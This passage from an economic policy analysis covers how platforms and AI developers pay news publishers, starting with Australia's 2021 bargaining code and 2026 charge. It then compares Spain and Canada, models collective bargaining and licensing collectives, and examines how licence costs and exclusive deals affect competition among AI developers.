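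The Treasury judged that these agreements were "highly unlikely" without the code. The evidence for this comes largely from publishers, who had a financial interest in praising the law, and Google was signing news deals in some countries that had no such law. But voluntary talks had failed in Australia, and the deals followed as soon as compulsion looked likely. The ABC said it had used the money to fill 57 regional positions, and Guardian Australia said its newsroom had grown by more than 40 journalists, though not all of them because of the deals.

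### Meta stops paying

Platforms can avoid the code by removing news. Facebook removed news for its Australian users for about a week in February 2021, before the code became law, and restored it once the government agreed to amendments, according to the News Media Coalition's *Australia leads in forcing big tech to help fund the news sector* (2026). Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country but, according to the University of Sydney (2025), eventually reached agreements with many publishers.

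Meta's contracts with Australian publishers ran for three years, and in March 2024 it refused to renew them, California Insider reports. The government could have designated Meta under the code, but the code covers only platforms that carry news. If Meta had removed news again, there would have been nothing to arbitrate, and every Australian publisher would have lost its Facebook readers, including the many that had never had a deal. The government expected Meta to remove news and did nothing, according to Inside Story.

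Meta had been paying to avoid designation, so once it could be confident that none would follow, it risked little by stopping. It also had little to lose on Facebook itself, since by its own account news makes up less than 3 percent of what people see in their feeds. Google's position was different. Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator, argues in the Melbourne Institute's *Three ways Australia can stop tech giants from walking away from journalism* that nobody can run a search engine without news. He puts Google's share of the annual payments at about 70 percent.

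### The 2026 charge

Australia's Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive on 20 August 2026, and it applies whether or not a platform carries news. It charges companies 2.75 percent of their Australian digital advertising revenue from search and social media, which they can reduce by paying publishers. According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), the charge applies to companies that earn more than A$250 million a year of this revenue and run either a social media service with more than 5 million monthly Australian users or a search service with more than 10 million. Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn are expected to owe the charge.

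Press reports often give older terms. The rate was 2.25 percent in the April draft, 2.5 percent in the bill the government introduced on 13 August, and 2.75 percent after a last-minute amendment. The minimum number of publishers rose from four to six and then to eight. *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a paper from the technology industry association CCIA, describes these changes.

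Each dollar paid to a large news group cuts the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar paid to a group with turnover below about A$50 million cuts it by A$2. No single group can account for more than a quarter of the charge. A company that pays fewer than eight groups gets no reduction.

Suppose a platform has A$2 billion of Australian advertising revenue, so its charge is A$55 million. It could cancel the whole charge in this way:

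| Paid to | Amount paid | Reduction in the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Three large groups | A$27.5m (A$9.2m each) | A$41.25m |
| Five small groups | A$6.9m (A$1.4m each) | A$13.75m |
| Total | A$34.4m | A$55m |

The deals save the platform more than A$20 million, and tax rules increase the saving. The Australian tax office (ATO) says companies can't deduct the charge from their taxable income, whereas they could normally deduct payments to publishers as a business expense.

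Any charge that platforms pay goes to news businesses. Ten percent goes to the news agency Australian Associated Press and to grants for very small outlets. The rest goes to registered publishers according to how many editorial staff they employ, with extra weight for small, regional and minority-serving ones. Julie Eisenberg points out in a 2026 commentary for the University of Technology Sydney that a publisher with a deal can also claim from this fund.

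Publishers would get more in total if the platform signed no deals, A$55 million instead of A$34.4 million. A large publishing group with a fifth of the weighted editorial staff would get A$9.9 million from the fund, slightly more than the A$9.2 million it could get from a deal. But if it turned down the deal and the platform found another partner, the fund would be empty and the group would get nothing, so each publisher has a reason to sign.

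The first charge covers 2025, which was over before Parliament voted, so existing contracts are the main way to reduce it. For this reason, Eisenberg expects that the fund may be substantial in its first year. For the second charge, Google and Meta, whose financial years end in December, need to have deals in place by 31 December 2026.

### Who still holds the power

The size of the charge roughly determines how much the platforms spend, but Sims's main criticism is that they choose who receives the money. The 2021 code would have required a designated platform to bargain with every registered publisher that asked, while under the incentive a platform can pick its partners. Sims made this criticism of the 2025 proposal and repeated it in The Guardian's *Labor’s news levy for tech giants is much needed* (2026), before the minimum rose to eight. The increase helps, but hundreds of outlets still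 can't force a platform to negotiate with them. Eisenberg, writing after the law passed, concludes that "the power hasn't really shifted".

Sims's comparison is a little generous to the old code. Sims says that Google and Facebook made deals with virtually all publishers, which is hard to reconcile with the radio networks' complaint or with Meta's refusal to deal with SBS. In practice the platforms chose their partners under the code too. Publishers have lost a right to arbitration that none of them ever used, though Google and Meta had negotiated because publishers might use it.

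In an earlier commentary for UTS (2026), Derek Wilding expects the deals to go mainly to Australia's larger media companies and smaller outlets to rely on whatever the charge raises. Because the limit for one group is a quarter of the charge, two or three big publishers could take most of the money, as in the example above.

Meta objects that publishers share their articles on its services voluntarily. CCIA complains that the charge applies even to platforms with no news, so it is unrelated to the benefit they get from news. CCIA is right, and this is also why platforms can no longer avoid the charge by removing news. CCIA adds that the law discriminates against American companies and may breach Australia's trade agreement with the United States, which forbids making a tax advantage conditional on buying domestic content. The thresholds apply regardless of nationality, and TikTok's owner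 is Chinese, but no Australian company is large enough to meet them. No tribunal has decided whether the offset breaches the agreement, which is a serious legal question.

California Insider reports that Google and Meta, responding to the draft, also objected that the law leaves out OpenAI. The law firm JWS (2026) reads the final text as excluding any search service that relies solely or mainly on large language models. KPMG describes a narrower exclusion, for AI services that answer without searching the internet. ChatGPT falls outside the law on JWS's reading but might fall inside on KPMG's, because it often searches the internet. The difference probably matters little for now, because even a covered service owes nothing until its Australian advertising revenue passes A$250 million.

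Google's AI Overviews, by contrast, are covered, because a search engine that summarises its results with a model is still a search engine. Google therefore pays the charge on advertising next to its AI answers, while the company behind a rival assistant pays nothing for answering the same question. The charge will also raise less if Australians move their questions to assistants. LSJ, an Australian legal journal, calls the exclusion of assistants a significant regulatory gap. The government says it will deal with AI separately.

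### Spain and Canada

Spain passed a law in 2014 that required news aggregators, sites that gather headlines and short extracts from many publishers, to pay a fee that publishers could not waive. Google closed Google News in Spain that December. The service carried no advertising, so closing it cost the company little, and Google's search engine kept linking to Spanish newspapers. Google News returned in 2022, after Spain changed the law to let publishers make their own agreements.

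The closure reduced publishers' readership. Athey, Mobius and Pál (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, compared Spanish users of Google News with similar people who hadn't used it. After the closure, the former users read about 20 percent less news overall and viewed about 10 percent fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Small publishers lost page views, while large ones saw no significant change. Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, estimated that daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8 to 14 percent, and also found larger losses at smaller outlets. Their estimate covers all of a site's visitors, not only those who had used Google News, so it implies a considerably bigger effect. Both studies contradict the claim that Google News, at least as it worked in 2014, mostly took readers away from publishers.

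Canada's Online News Act of 2023 followed the Australian model, including final-offer arbitration, but did not require a minister to designate platforms. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August. Google threatened to remove links to Canadian news from its search engine, then agreed in November to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, into a fund for news organisations in return for an exemption from bargaining. The government had estimated that its rules would cost Google C$172 million.

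The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian university project, found a year later that Canadian news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. That figure doesn't include visits to the outlets' own websites, but the loss was severe for local outlets that reached people mainly through Facebook. Meta seems to have lost almost nothing. Data from the tracking firm Similarweb, reported by Reuters, showed that Canadians spent about as much time on Facebook in the first weeks of the ban as before.

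### Paying or leaving

A platform pays under a law like these when leaving would cost it more than the payment.

| Law | Company | What leaving meant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2014 | Google | Closing an aggregator with no advertising | It left |
| Australia, 2021 | Google | Running a search engine without Australian news, or withdrawing it | It paid |
| Australia, 2021 | Meta | Removing news from Facebook | It paid for three years, then stopped |
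| Canada, 2023 | Google | Removing news from search | It paid a fixed sum |
| Canada, 2023 | Meta | Removing news from Facebook and Instagram | It left |

Google appears on both sides of the table, so the outcome depended on the product rather than the company's general attitude to paying. Meta's first Australian deals are harder to explain, because if it could have dropped news with little loss in 2024, it could probably have done so in 2021. It may have valued news more then, or it may have thought A$70 million a year was a fair price for avoiding a fight that other governments were watching. After Canada copied the Australian law, paying in one country looked more likely to lead to having to pay in others.

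Under Australia's 2026 charge, platforms can no longer avoid paying by dropping news. Meta can now avoid paying only by giving up its advertising business in Australia. The British rules for Google instead reduce what publishers lose if they refuse to let it use their content, and do not require payment.

### Whether AI developers would stay

Australia's 2021 code covers news that a service "makes available" by reproducing it, linking to it or giving an extract. An assistant that quotes an article and links to it seems to fit. It is less clear that the code covers an assistant that retells the story in its own words, although the Act states that these aren't the only ways to make news available. Training fits worst, because a developer may have copied a newspaper's archive in another country years ago, and no Australian reader sees the articles.

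Even if a law covered all of these uses, a developer might lose little money by dropping the news. Suppose an assistant earns A$400 million a year from Australian customers, who mostly use it to write code, draft letters and answer general questions. Answers drawn from Australian news account for A$8 million of that. If arbitrators ordered the developer to pay publishers A$20 million a year, it would lose less by no longer using Australian news, much as Meta stopped carrying news in Canada.

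When Facebook blocked news, it lost that content, but an AI model keeps what it has learned from old articles. If A$3 million of the A$8 million comes from answers that rely on the model's training, such as those about past elections, removing news from grounding costs the developer only A$5 million. Free sources could make up part of that loss. Arbitration would therefore give publishers less leverage over AI developers than over a search engine, unless the law also gave them a claim for past training.

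Canadian outlets suffered when Facebook dropped them because it had been bringing them an audience. Assistants send publishers few readers, so publishers would lose little if an assistant stopped citing them. A government that legislated for AI could therefore worry less about retaliation against publishers than Australia did in 2024, but it would have to worry more about the developer withdrawing its whole product from the country, as Google once threatened to do with search.

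That larger threat is expensive to carry out. A charge like the 2026 one, applied to all of the assistant's Australian revenue, would cost its developer A$11 million a year, or about A$7.3 million if it paid large publishers instead. To avoid the charge, the developer would have to give up A$400 million of sales. But a small foreign developer with a few thousand Australian subscribers might well leave, though any sensible threshold would exempt it. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may earn nothing in Australia, in which case a charge could fall only on the companies that run the model for Australian users.

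A charge on AI developers would also need to apply to different revenue. Australia taxes advertising revenue, while AI developers earn much of their money from subscriptions and business customers. A developer whose assistant earned A$300 million from subscriptions and A$100 million from advertising would owe nothing under the current law, even if the law covered chatbots.

A charge on all revenue would apply to the developer, but it would have the problem CCIA complains about. The developer would owe the same amount whether it used a great deal of Australian journalism or none. Publishers would get money they couldn't get by bargaining, but the amount would depend on how much Australians used the assistant for things like writing letters and computer programs, rather than on what the news was worth to the developer.

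## Collective bargaining by content producers

Content producers can also try to raise their price without a government charge by jointly withholding their content. The ten newspapers that cover the same events get a total of 2.5 when each bargains alone and 50 when they bargain together, but they get the 50 only if nearly all of them stay in the group.

### When a few newspapers sign alone

If three of the ten newspapers sign separately, the developer has coverage worth 90 of the 100. The other seven can then withhold only 10, and an equal split gives them 5, compared with the 50 that all ten could have had together.

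| Newspapers that sign alone | Value the developer already has | Value the group can withhold | Group's fee | Fee for each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 96 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |

The first departure reduces the group's fee the most, from 50 to 20. The developer could therefore pay the first newspaper up to 30 to leave, but a newspaper that would get 5 by staying would gain by accepting 6. The remaining members then expect 2.2 each and will leave for slightly more. After a second departure, they expect 1.25 each and will again leave for slightly more. By making separate deals with three newspapers in turn, the developer could license all ten for about 13.5.

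A newspaper may sign its own deal early even if it wants the group to succeed. If it expects three others to leave, staying in the group is worth 0.7 to it, less than an offer of 1. Secrecy makes early signing more likely because members can't see who else is negotiating.

Members could prevent departures by giving the group the exclusive right to license their work. But a newspaper would rather stay outside such a group and collect the large payment for signing first. One solution is a contract that takes effect only when all ten have signed. A newspaper that declines then stops the group from forming and gets 0.25 instead of 5. Ten newspapers might manage this, but thousands of publishers could not, and a lower threshold would again give them a reason to stay outside.

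Publishers that have already signed can join collective bargaining later, since most licences expire. If all the contracts ended on the same day, the whole industry could bargain at once. But they end at different times (News Corp's contract with OpenAI runs until 2029), so a developer always has some publishers under contract while it negotiates with the rest.

### An intermediary for all creators

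*Market Design for AI* proposes an intermediary that bargains with the AI firm on behalf of every creator. It is meant to raise creators' pay and get them to do as much work as is worthwhile. An hourly rate alone can't do both. In the earlier example, an original creator's hundredth hour of work costs the creator $100 and earns the firm $100, so 100 hours are worthwhile, but the firm offers only $50 an hour and gets 50 hours.

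| | Firm sets the rate at $50 | Rate of $100 | Rate of $100, less a lump sum of $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Firm's revenue | $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment to the creator | $2,500 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| Cost of the creator's effort | $1,250 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Creator's gain | $1,250 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Firm's gain | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |

The creator works 100 hours only if the last hour pays $100. At that rate the firm pays out everything it earns, so it would lose money after covering the intermediary's running costs and would refuse the deal. The proposal keeps the $100 rate and adds a lump sum to divide the gain. Because the lump sum doesn't depend on hours, it doesn't change how much the creator works. In this example the creator pays it to the firm, and in practice the intermediary would deduct it from the creator's pay. When creators'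 work overlaps, the firm can end up paying the lump sum to the creators, because hourly pay based on the last hour's value adds up to less than the combined work is worth.

The figures in the last column assume equal bargaining power, no running costs and no income for either side if talks fail. The firm then earns the same $2,500 as before, and the creator's gain doubles because the extra 50 hours are worth more than they cost.

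The intermediary would divide the creators' money by modeling everyone's effort as rising together from zero to the efficient level, and crediting each creator with the value their effort adds along the way. This gives more of the gain to original creators, whose hours stay valuable as everyone's effort rises, and is meant to offset the originality penalty.

The firm could offer the same kind of two-part payment without an intermediary. It would pay the creator $100 an hour, charge a $5,000 fee in advance, and keep the whole gain. *Market Design for AI* suggests that creators would be unlikely to pay a buyer thousands of dollars upfront and trust it to pay their wages later.

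The proposal assumes an intermediary that has no interests of its own, knows each creator's costs, originality and other opportunities, and can write contracts based on effort. For these reasons, *Market Design for AI* presents the proposal as a benchmark. It leaves open whether creators would join voluntarily or the law would have to make them. The newspaper example suggests that a voluntary group would be fragile, because the creators a firm would most want to sign individually are the ones whose departure would hurt the group most.

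### Who has joined, and who has paid

Collecting societies have done a simpler form of collective bargaining for decades. As Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) explains, they pool many owners' rights, sell licences, monitor use and divide the income, so users don't have to negotiate with every owner. This doesn't necessarily raise the price, because a society can reduce everyone's paperwork without being able to withhold much content.

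The Copyright Clearance Center, an American body that licenses the copying of journals and books, now sells a collective licence for AI training. The licence is voluntary and non-exclusive, so publishers can still sell training rights directly. Copyright Clearance Center's *AI Systems Training License* (2026) limits it to content that the buyer has already bought or subscribed to.

#### The Internet Licensing Collective

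The Internet Licensing Collective sells pooled rights, as the American songwriters' societies ASCAP and BMI do for music. It began in September 2025 as the RSL Collective. RSL stands for Really Simple Licensing, a free technical standard that lets websites publish licence terms in a form bots can read. RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) lists Reddit, People Inc., Yahoo, Ziff Davis and Medium among the first supporters. The collective sold its first licence to Yahoo.

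It had just over 50 partners in November 2025 (Guaglione, 2025, *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*). A year later it launched under its new name with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to the announcement quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). It did grow, though the two counts use different units, since one company can own dozens of brands.

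The collective can withhold much less than its membership suggests, because its partnerships are non-exclusive. Reddit already licenses its posts to Google, and People Inc. has contracts with OpenAI and Meta. In talks with any of those developers, the collective is in the same position as the seven newspapers. Members can block bots from their own sites, and Digiday reported that the collective was working with the network company Fastly to admit only bots whose owners had agreed to a licence. But this doesn't stop a developer from getting the same facts from a site outside the collective.

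Yahoo is a weak test of whether the collective can make a reluctant company pay. It supported RSL from the start, and it publishes news and finance pages, so it belongs to the group it is buying from. Its AI search engine, Scout, runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude and finds sources partly through Microsoft's Bing, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026). Yahoo's fee pays for content that appears in Scout's answers, and Anthropic, which trained the underlying model, is not the collective's customer.

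The collective divides Yahoo's fee according to how much of a publisher's content an answer uses and whether the answer credits the publisher. In an example from Guaglione, a publisher whose article Scout uses to check a fact might get less than the Associated Press would for detailed election results shown under its name. The method is practical because a search engine can count uses. But neither criterion accounts for how hard a report is to replace, so an exclusive would earn no more than a routine story that Scout used and credited in the same way.

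Supporters expect large sums from collective licensing. In *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026), John Boyden, RSL's head of partnerships, spoke of a "$100 billion opportunity", about twice OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026. According to Guaglione, a report by Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. For OpenAI alone, that would be $7.5 billion to $17.5 billion a year. News Corp's contract pays it 0.1 percent, though News Corp is one publisher and Mather's estimate covers the whole market. To get a share close to Mather's estimate, a collective would need to be able to withhold most of the content developers use, and no existing collective can.

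#### SPUR

In early 2026, five British news organisations (the BBC, the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Daily Telegraph* and Sky News) announced SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights). SPUR's aims include setting rules for responsible AI use and reducing "friction" in licensing, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *To survive the AI age, publishers are finally working together*. By October it had more than 80 members, including *The New York Times*, the news agency AFP and *The Economist*, according to Entangled Text's *News publishers expand AI coalition as legal fights* (2026).

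SPUR sets standards and doesn't sell a joint licence, so no developer has paid it and it has no common price to defend. Its main product so far is a standard for reporting how AI agents use and cite publishers' work. The standard could still improve the terms of individual deals, because publishers currently know little about how AI products use their pages.

Emily Bell, who wrote the *Columbia Journalism Review* article and is a non-executive director of *The Guardian*'s parent company, asks whether a global SPUR should admit *The Washington Post* or CBS News, whose owners' fortunes come partly from the AI economy. Members like these have less to gain from a high price for content. Yahoo's place in the Internet Licensing Collective raises the same problem.

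#### Britain, the United States and Denmark

A collective licence for generative AI is being prepared in Britain. Publishers' Licensing Services, a non-profit that represents publishers, developed it with the Copyright Licensing Agency and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. According to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*, publishers choose whether to join, and AI companies will pay a fee to use the works through an online content store. Because joining is optional, the scheme can withhold only the works its members include.

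It is not yet clear whether developers will buy licences through the scheme. Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) still calls collective licensing "a possible route" and names no buyer. It cites $3.2 billion in known AI data licensing revenue since 2023, but developers have spent most of that on direct deals.

American news publishers can opt in to licences negotiated by their trade association, the News/Media Alliance. The alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) describes one with ProRata, a start-up that shares its advertising revenue, and Digiday reports another with Bria, an image-generation company. Danielle Coffey, who runs the alliance, told Digiday that such deals are attractive because both sides can start from a template instead of holding numerous meetings. This helps medium-sized publishers whose emails to OpenAI go unanswered. But ProRata and Bria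 are small buyers, and an opt-in licence gives large buyers no new reason to pay.

Denmark comes closest to the group of ten. Nearly all of its news publishers negotiate with technology companies through the DPCMO, a joint body they created. The DPCMO has reached agreements with Google and Microsoft over search. It has no agreement with OpenAI, which it is suing over the use of Danish articles.

Full coverage gives Danish publishers a strong bargaining position, but even half of what Danish news is worth to OpenAI may not be much money. OpenAI could also drop Danish news, as Meta dropped Canadian news. The lawsuit matters because a court could order OpenAI to pay for articles it has already used, while the publishers' refusal to license would affect only future ones.

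### When joint bargaining is a cartel

Competitors who agree on a price and refuse to sell for less normally break competition law, and facing a powerful buyer is not usually a defence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* lists antitrust risk among the unsettled questions about RSL. SPUR's focus on technical standards is legally safer, since competitors can usually agree on how to measure something without agreeing on what to charge.

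The antitrust case against joint bargaining is stronger for newspapers than for record companies. Joint bargaining raises the newspapers' fee from 2.5 to 50 but would lower that of the three record companies in the earlier example from 90 to 50. A competition authority therefore has most reason to stop the producers that gain most from bargaining together. The newspapers' best defense is that higher fees would pay for more reporting. *Market Design for AI* supports this argument for work not yet made, but a higher price for an archive produces no new work.

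American law has allowed songwriters to license their work collectively through ASCAP and BMI, which have operated since 1941 under settlements with the Department of Justice. The two organisations may take only non-exclusive rights from songwriters, they must license anyone who asks, and a federal court sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that their blanket licences were not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no individual songwriter could offer a licence for millions of songs.

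Under these rules the societies can't refuse a buyer. Their leverage comes from copyright suits against bars and broadcasters that play music without a licence. A content collective on the same model could spread the cost of selling licences and perhaps of lawsuits, but it couldn't organise the joint refusal that earns the ten newspapers 50. Exclusive rights would make a joint refusal possible but would also make the collective look more like a cartel.

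Congress can grant antitrust exemptions, and *Market Design for AI* expects its proposed intermediary to need one. An early version of the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let news publishers bargain jointly with large online platforms, or jointly withhold their articles, for four years. A Senate committee approved a later version in 2022, but it did not become law. The Protect Working Musicians Act, introduced in 2023, would have let independent musicians bargain jointly with AI developers and streaming services, but it also failed. Australia's 2021 code did let news businesses bargain as a group.

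### Three kinds of collective licence

Legislators can also change how far a collective licence reaches, without relying on producers to hold together.

| | Voluntary | Extended | Statutory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work the licence covers | Members' | Members' and similar non-members', unless they opt out | Everyone's |
| Who sets the price | The collective and the developer | The collective and the developer | An authority |
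| How a producer can refuse | By not joining | By opting out | It can't |

The Nordic countries developed extended licences in the 1960s so that broadcasters could use works without tracing every owner. If seven of the ten newspapers belong to a collective and nobody can trace the owners of the other three, a voluntary licence gives the developer coverage worth 98, for which the seven get 49. An extended licence also covers the other three, which raises the value to 100 and the fee to 50. The extra coverage is worth little because the newspapers overlap, but the developer no longer risks a suit from an owner who turns up later. If the other three have signed separate deals, extending the licence doesn't help the seven, because the developer still has coverage worth 90 without the seven.

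A statutory licence replaces bargaining. In the United States, anyone may record a new version of a published song by paying a rate that government-appointed judges set. If an authority set the newspapers' total fee at 20 and they shared it equally, each would get 2, which is eight times what a newspaper gets alone but less than half of what it gets in a group that stays together. A newspaper's view of a statutory licence should therefore depend on whether it expects the group to last. A record company that can get 30 alone would have good reason to oppose a licence.

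In *Generative AI*, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson (2025) considered collective licensing as a possible compromise and compared AI with earlier technologies that disrupted copyright, including photocopying, home taping and mass digitisation. The histories of those technologies give mixed evidence about what would work for AI.

The history of photocopying licences supports voluntary collective bargaining, though the courts helped. A speaker at an April 2026 panel recalled that the Copyright Clearance Center did modest business until 1994, when a federal appeals court ruled that Texaco's systematic copying of journal articles was not fair use (notes in Tushnet 2026). The availability of a licence helped the publishers win, because the court could see what income the copying cost them. The same appeals court reviews the decisions of Judge Stein, who is hearing the *New York Times* case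 against OpenAI, so publishers that build a working market for AI licences may also strengthen their lawsuits. But Judges Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count lost training fees as market harm, reasoning that copyright owners weren't entitled to that market.

Congress put a royalty on digital audio recorders in 1992, and the panel speaker thought that experience counted against using a levy for AI. Music soon moved to computers and portable MP3 players, which the royalty did not cover. A levy written for today's chatbots could similarly miss the products that replace them.

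Google's book-scanning project shows how hard it is to create an extended licence without legislation. Google reached a settlement with American authors and publishers that would have let it sell access to millions of scanned books unless the copyright owners objected. A judge rejected the settlement in 2011, partly because it covered owners who had never agreed to it and would have given Google an advantage over its competitors.

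### The argument over a statutory licence

A 2025 study for the European Parliament favours a statutory licence, which is compulsory and has a rate set by a regulator. In the study's economic model, this leaves people better off than the other regimes under most of the assumptions tested. Licensing markets alone risk high costs for clearing rights and too little training data, while letting developers train for free would weaken the incentive to create. The study also finds that users, not AI companies, bear most of the cost of royalties, so it recommends a "modest" (as quoted by PYMNTS) rate, just high enough to keep people producing new work.

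A modest rate would disappoint producers who want a share of what their work contributes. The study concerns the level of pay needed to keep new work coming, which could be far less than the 50 that the ten newspapers could get by bargaining together.

The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026 urged the European Commission to support voluntary collective agreements and to make AI providers disclose the content they use, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). If a provider failed to do so, courts would presume infringement unless it proved otherwise. This would strengthen producers' threat to sue, while a statutory licence would remove it.

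Rights holders object to losing that threat. Stephens (2026), in *Litigation vs. Licensing for AI Training*, compares a state-run fund to paying farmers for stolen crops on terms the government chooses, and argues that litigation is "the stick that is needed to facilitate licensing". Many producers would lose little by giving up the right to refuse training, which they have little power to enforce anyway, but far more by giving up the right to refuse grounding. A law could reasonably impose a statutory licence for training and leave grounding to negotiation.

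The opposite objection is that nobody could calculate the fee. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues that models use billions of inputs and that valuing one of them at the training stage may be impossible. This is a strong argument against basing payment on each work's marginal contribution, but a statutory licence doesn't have to work that way. An authority could set the total as a share of developers' revenue and divide it by rough measures, as collecting societies divide music royalties by counting plays. The division would be crude, and training has no equivalent of play counts.

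*Market Design for AI* identifies a problem with setting the total payment. An authority can start from the prices of books and subscriptions, because people were buying them long before AI. But if AI developers become the main customers for some kinds of work, there will be no other market to take a price from, and the authority will have to guess. If it sets the rate too low, it will repeat the underpayment that the intermediary was meant to fix.

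Fagan (2026) proposes a standard licence only as a fallback, for cases where producers are likely to withdraw valuable material and bargaining can't realistically prevent it. This avoids paying for content that would be available anyway. But publishers whose work is easy to replace would get nothing, because withdrawing it wouldn't make a model worse. Most of the unpaid majority are in that position.

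The speaker in Tushnet's notes said that no national scheme can avoid arbitrage, meaning that developers can train wherever copying is cheapest. A law could avoid this by charging for sales to local users instead of for copying, as Australia charges for local advertising. A licence for grounding is less exposed to arbitrage, because the developer needs fresh articles from the country whose news its users are asking about.

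Whichever licence a country adopts, the money may not reach the people who did the work. Licensing under European copyright law pays whoever holds the rights, often a publisher or record label, according to a University of Amsterdam paper reported by Rijo (2026) in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. The paper examines residual rights, which let authors claim payment after selling their copyright, and levies on AI. An authors' society helps organise the British scheme, so writers have a body through which to claim a share, but a reporter employed by one of the ten newspapers would have to bargain with the newspaper.

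## How licensing affects concentration among AI developers

Licensing payments affect which companies can afford to develop AI. If only the largest can pay, producers will have few buyers. In a November 2025 symposium on AI licensing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, the economist Peukert argues that current deals are leading to this outcome.

Peukert treats a licence as a fixed cost, which a developer pays in full whatever its size. A large developer can spread the cost over more users, so smaller rivals struggle to match its prices. Some contracts also stop the producer from selling to anyone else. As rivals drop out, the remaining developers can charge users more and pay producers less. Peukert expects publishers to consolidate too, because only the largest can negotiate directly with AI companies. Weinberg (2024) had already warned that large media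 companies want the biggest possible share of the licensing money, and so have no reason to set a standard that pays everyone else.

### One licence bill, two developers

Suppose every developer that wants good answers about news, science and sport has to buy the same set of licences for $300 million a year. A large developer has 500 million users, a small one has 5 million, and each user brings in $20 a year.

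| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10bn | $100m |
| Licence bill | $300m | $300m |
| Licence cost per user | $0.60 | $60 |
| Licence bill as a share of revenue | 3% | 300% |

The small developer can't pay, so it closes or gives worse answers, and some of its users move to the large developer. The large developer's cost per user then falls further.

This example assumes that producers charge both developers the same price, but they have little reason to. Copying doesn't use up an article, so if producers sold the same licences to the small developer for $3 million, nearly all of that would be extra income. Both developers would then pay 3 percent of their revenue. The Internet Licensing Collective's fee already rises with the buyer's revenue. In Publishers Weekly's *As Industry Demands AI Licensing Frameworks, Emerging Tech Can Help*, a Condé Nast executive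 says the company is working on licences with smaller AI companies as well as major ones. A publisher might still refuse to sell cheaply to a start-up if it feared that OpenAI would ask for the same price at renewal.

The work of arranging licences is harder to scale down. Peukert mentions negotiating the contracts, auditing them and integrating the content. If a developer needs 200 contracts and each takes $100,000 of legal and engineering work, the total is $20 million, or 0.2 percent of the large developer's revenue and 20 percent of the small one's. Marketplaces and collective licences reduce this cost. But Brookings notes that most marketplace start-ups depend on venture capital, so the large technology companies could end up buying them.

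A small developer could also go without licences, which would hurt it only if the content were hard to replace. Fan and colleagues trained small models without news publishers' content, and these did no worse on general tests. So the overlap between publishers' content and other sources, which keeps publishers' fees low, also makes it easier for new developers to enter the market. That would change if courts required a licence for every source, because developers could no longer get the same facts for free.

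### Paying a producer to stay off rivals

An exclusive contract can shut out a rival even if that rival is able to pay. *Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts* describes a bottleneck in which such a contract can be cheap because sellers have little to lose by signing it.

In the earlier example of two assistants with 10 million users each, the publisher pays $300,000 to join each one and keeps nothing. Suppose the first assistant's developer cuts its charge to $290,000 on condition that the publisher stays off the second. The publisher agrees because it now keeps $10,000. The first developer gives up $10,000, while the second loses $300,000 in fees and the publisher's work. The second developer can reply with a better offer, and if the two keep bidding, the publisher may keep much of the value of its access to users. Exclusivity can therefore help the publisher,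 even though it harms the losing platform.

When a developer pays a publisher for an exclusive license, it has to compensate the publisher for the other sales it gives up. The publisher in the 50-million-user example would gain $1.1 million a year from licensing a rival with 30 million users, so the first assistant's developer must offer at least that much extra. If each user is worth $20 a year, the developer recovers that $1.1 million once 55,000 people, fewer than 0.2 percent of the rival's users, switch to its assistant.

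Fewer may switch if the rival has licensed other newspapers with the same stories. To leave the rival without news, the first assistant would have to sign all ten newspapers, and the last one could demand a high price because it alone is worth 60 of the 100 to the rival. Users who have both assistants can also use the first for that publisher's work and the second for everything else. Exclusivity is most likely to make users switch when people use a single assistant and the content has no close substitute, as might be true of a famous song catalogue.

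Paying a publisher not to license its content to any other developer can be expensive. Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year, so OpenAI would have had to roughly double its own payment to get exclusive access. Excluding only a start-up costs far less, since licensing to one with 300,000 users would be worth about $11,000 a year to the publisher in the example.

### How many deals are exclusive

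García, a legal scholar who also wrote for the symposium, treats exclusive contracts as normal practice and says they build "data moats" around the largest developers. García's examples are OpenAI's deals with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, and Amazon's with the *New York Times*. Most of the public evidence is against this view.

| Producer | Developers that have licensed its content |
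|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Amazon, Meta |
| Reddit | Google, OpenAI |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta |
| People Inc. | OpenAI, Meta |
| *Le Monde* | OpenAI, Meta |

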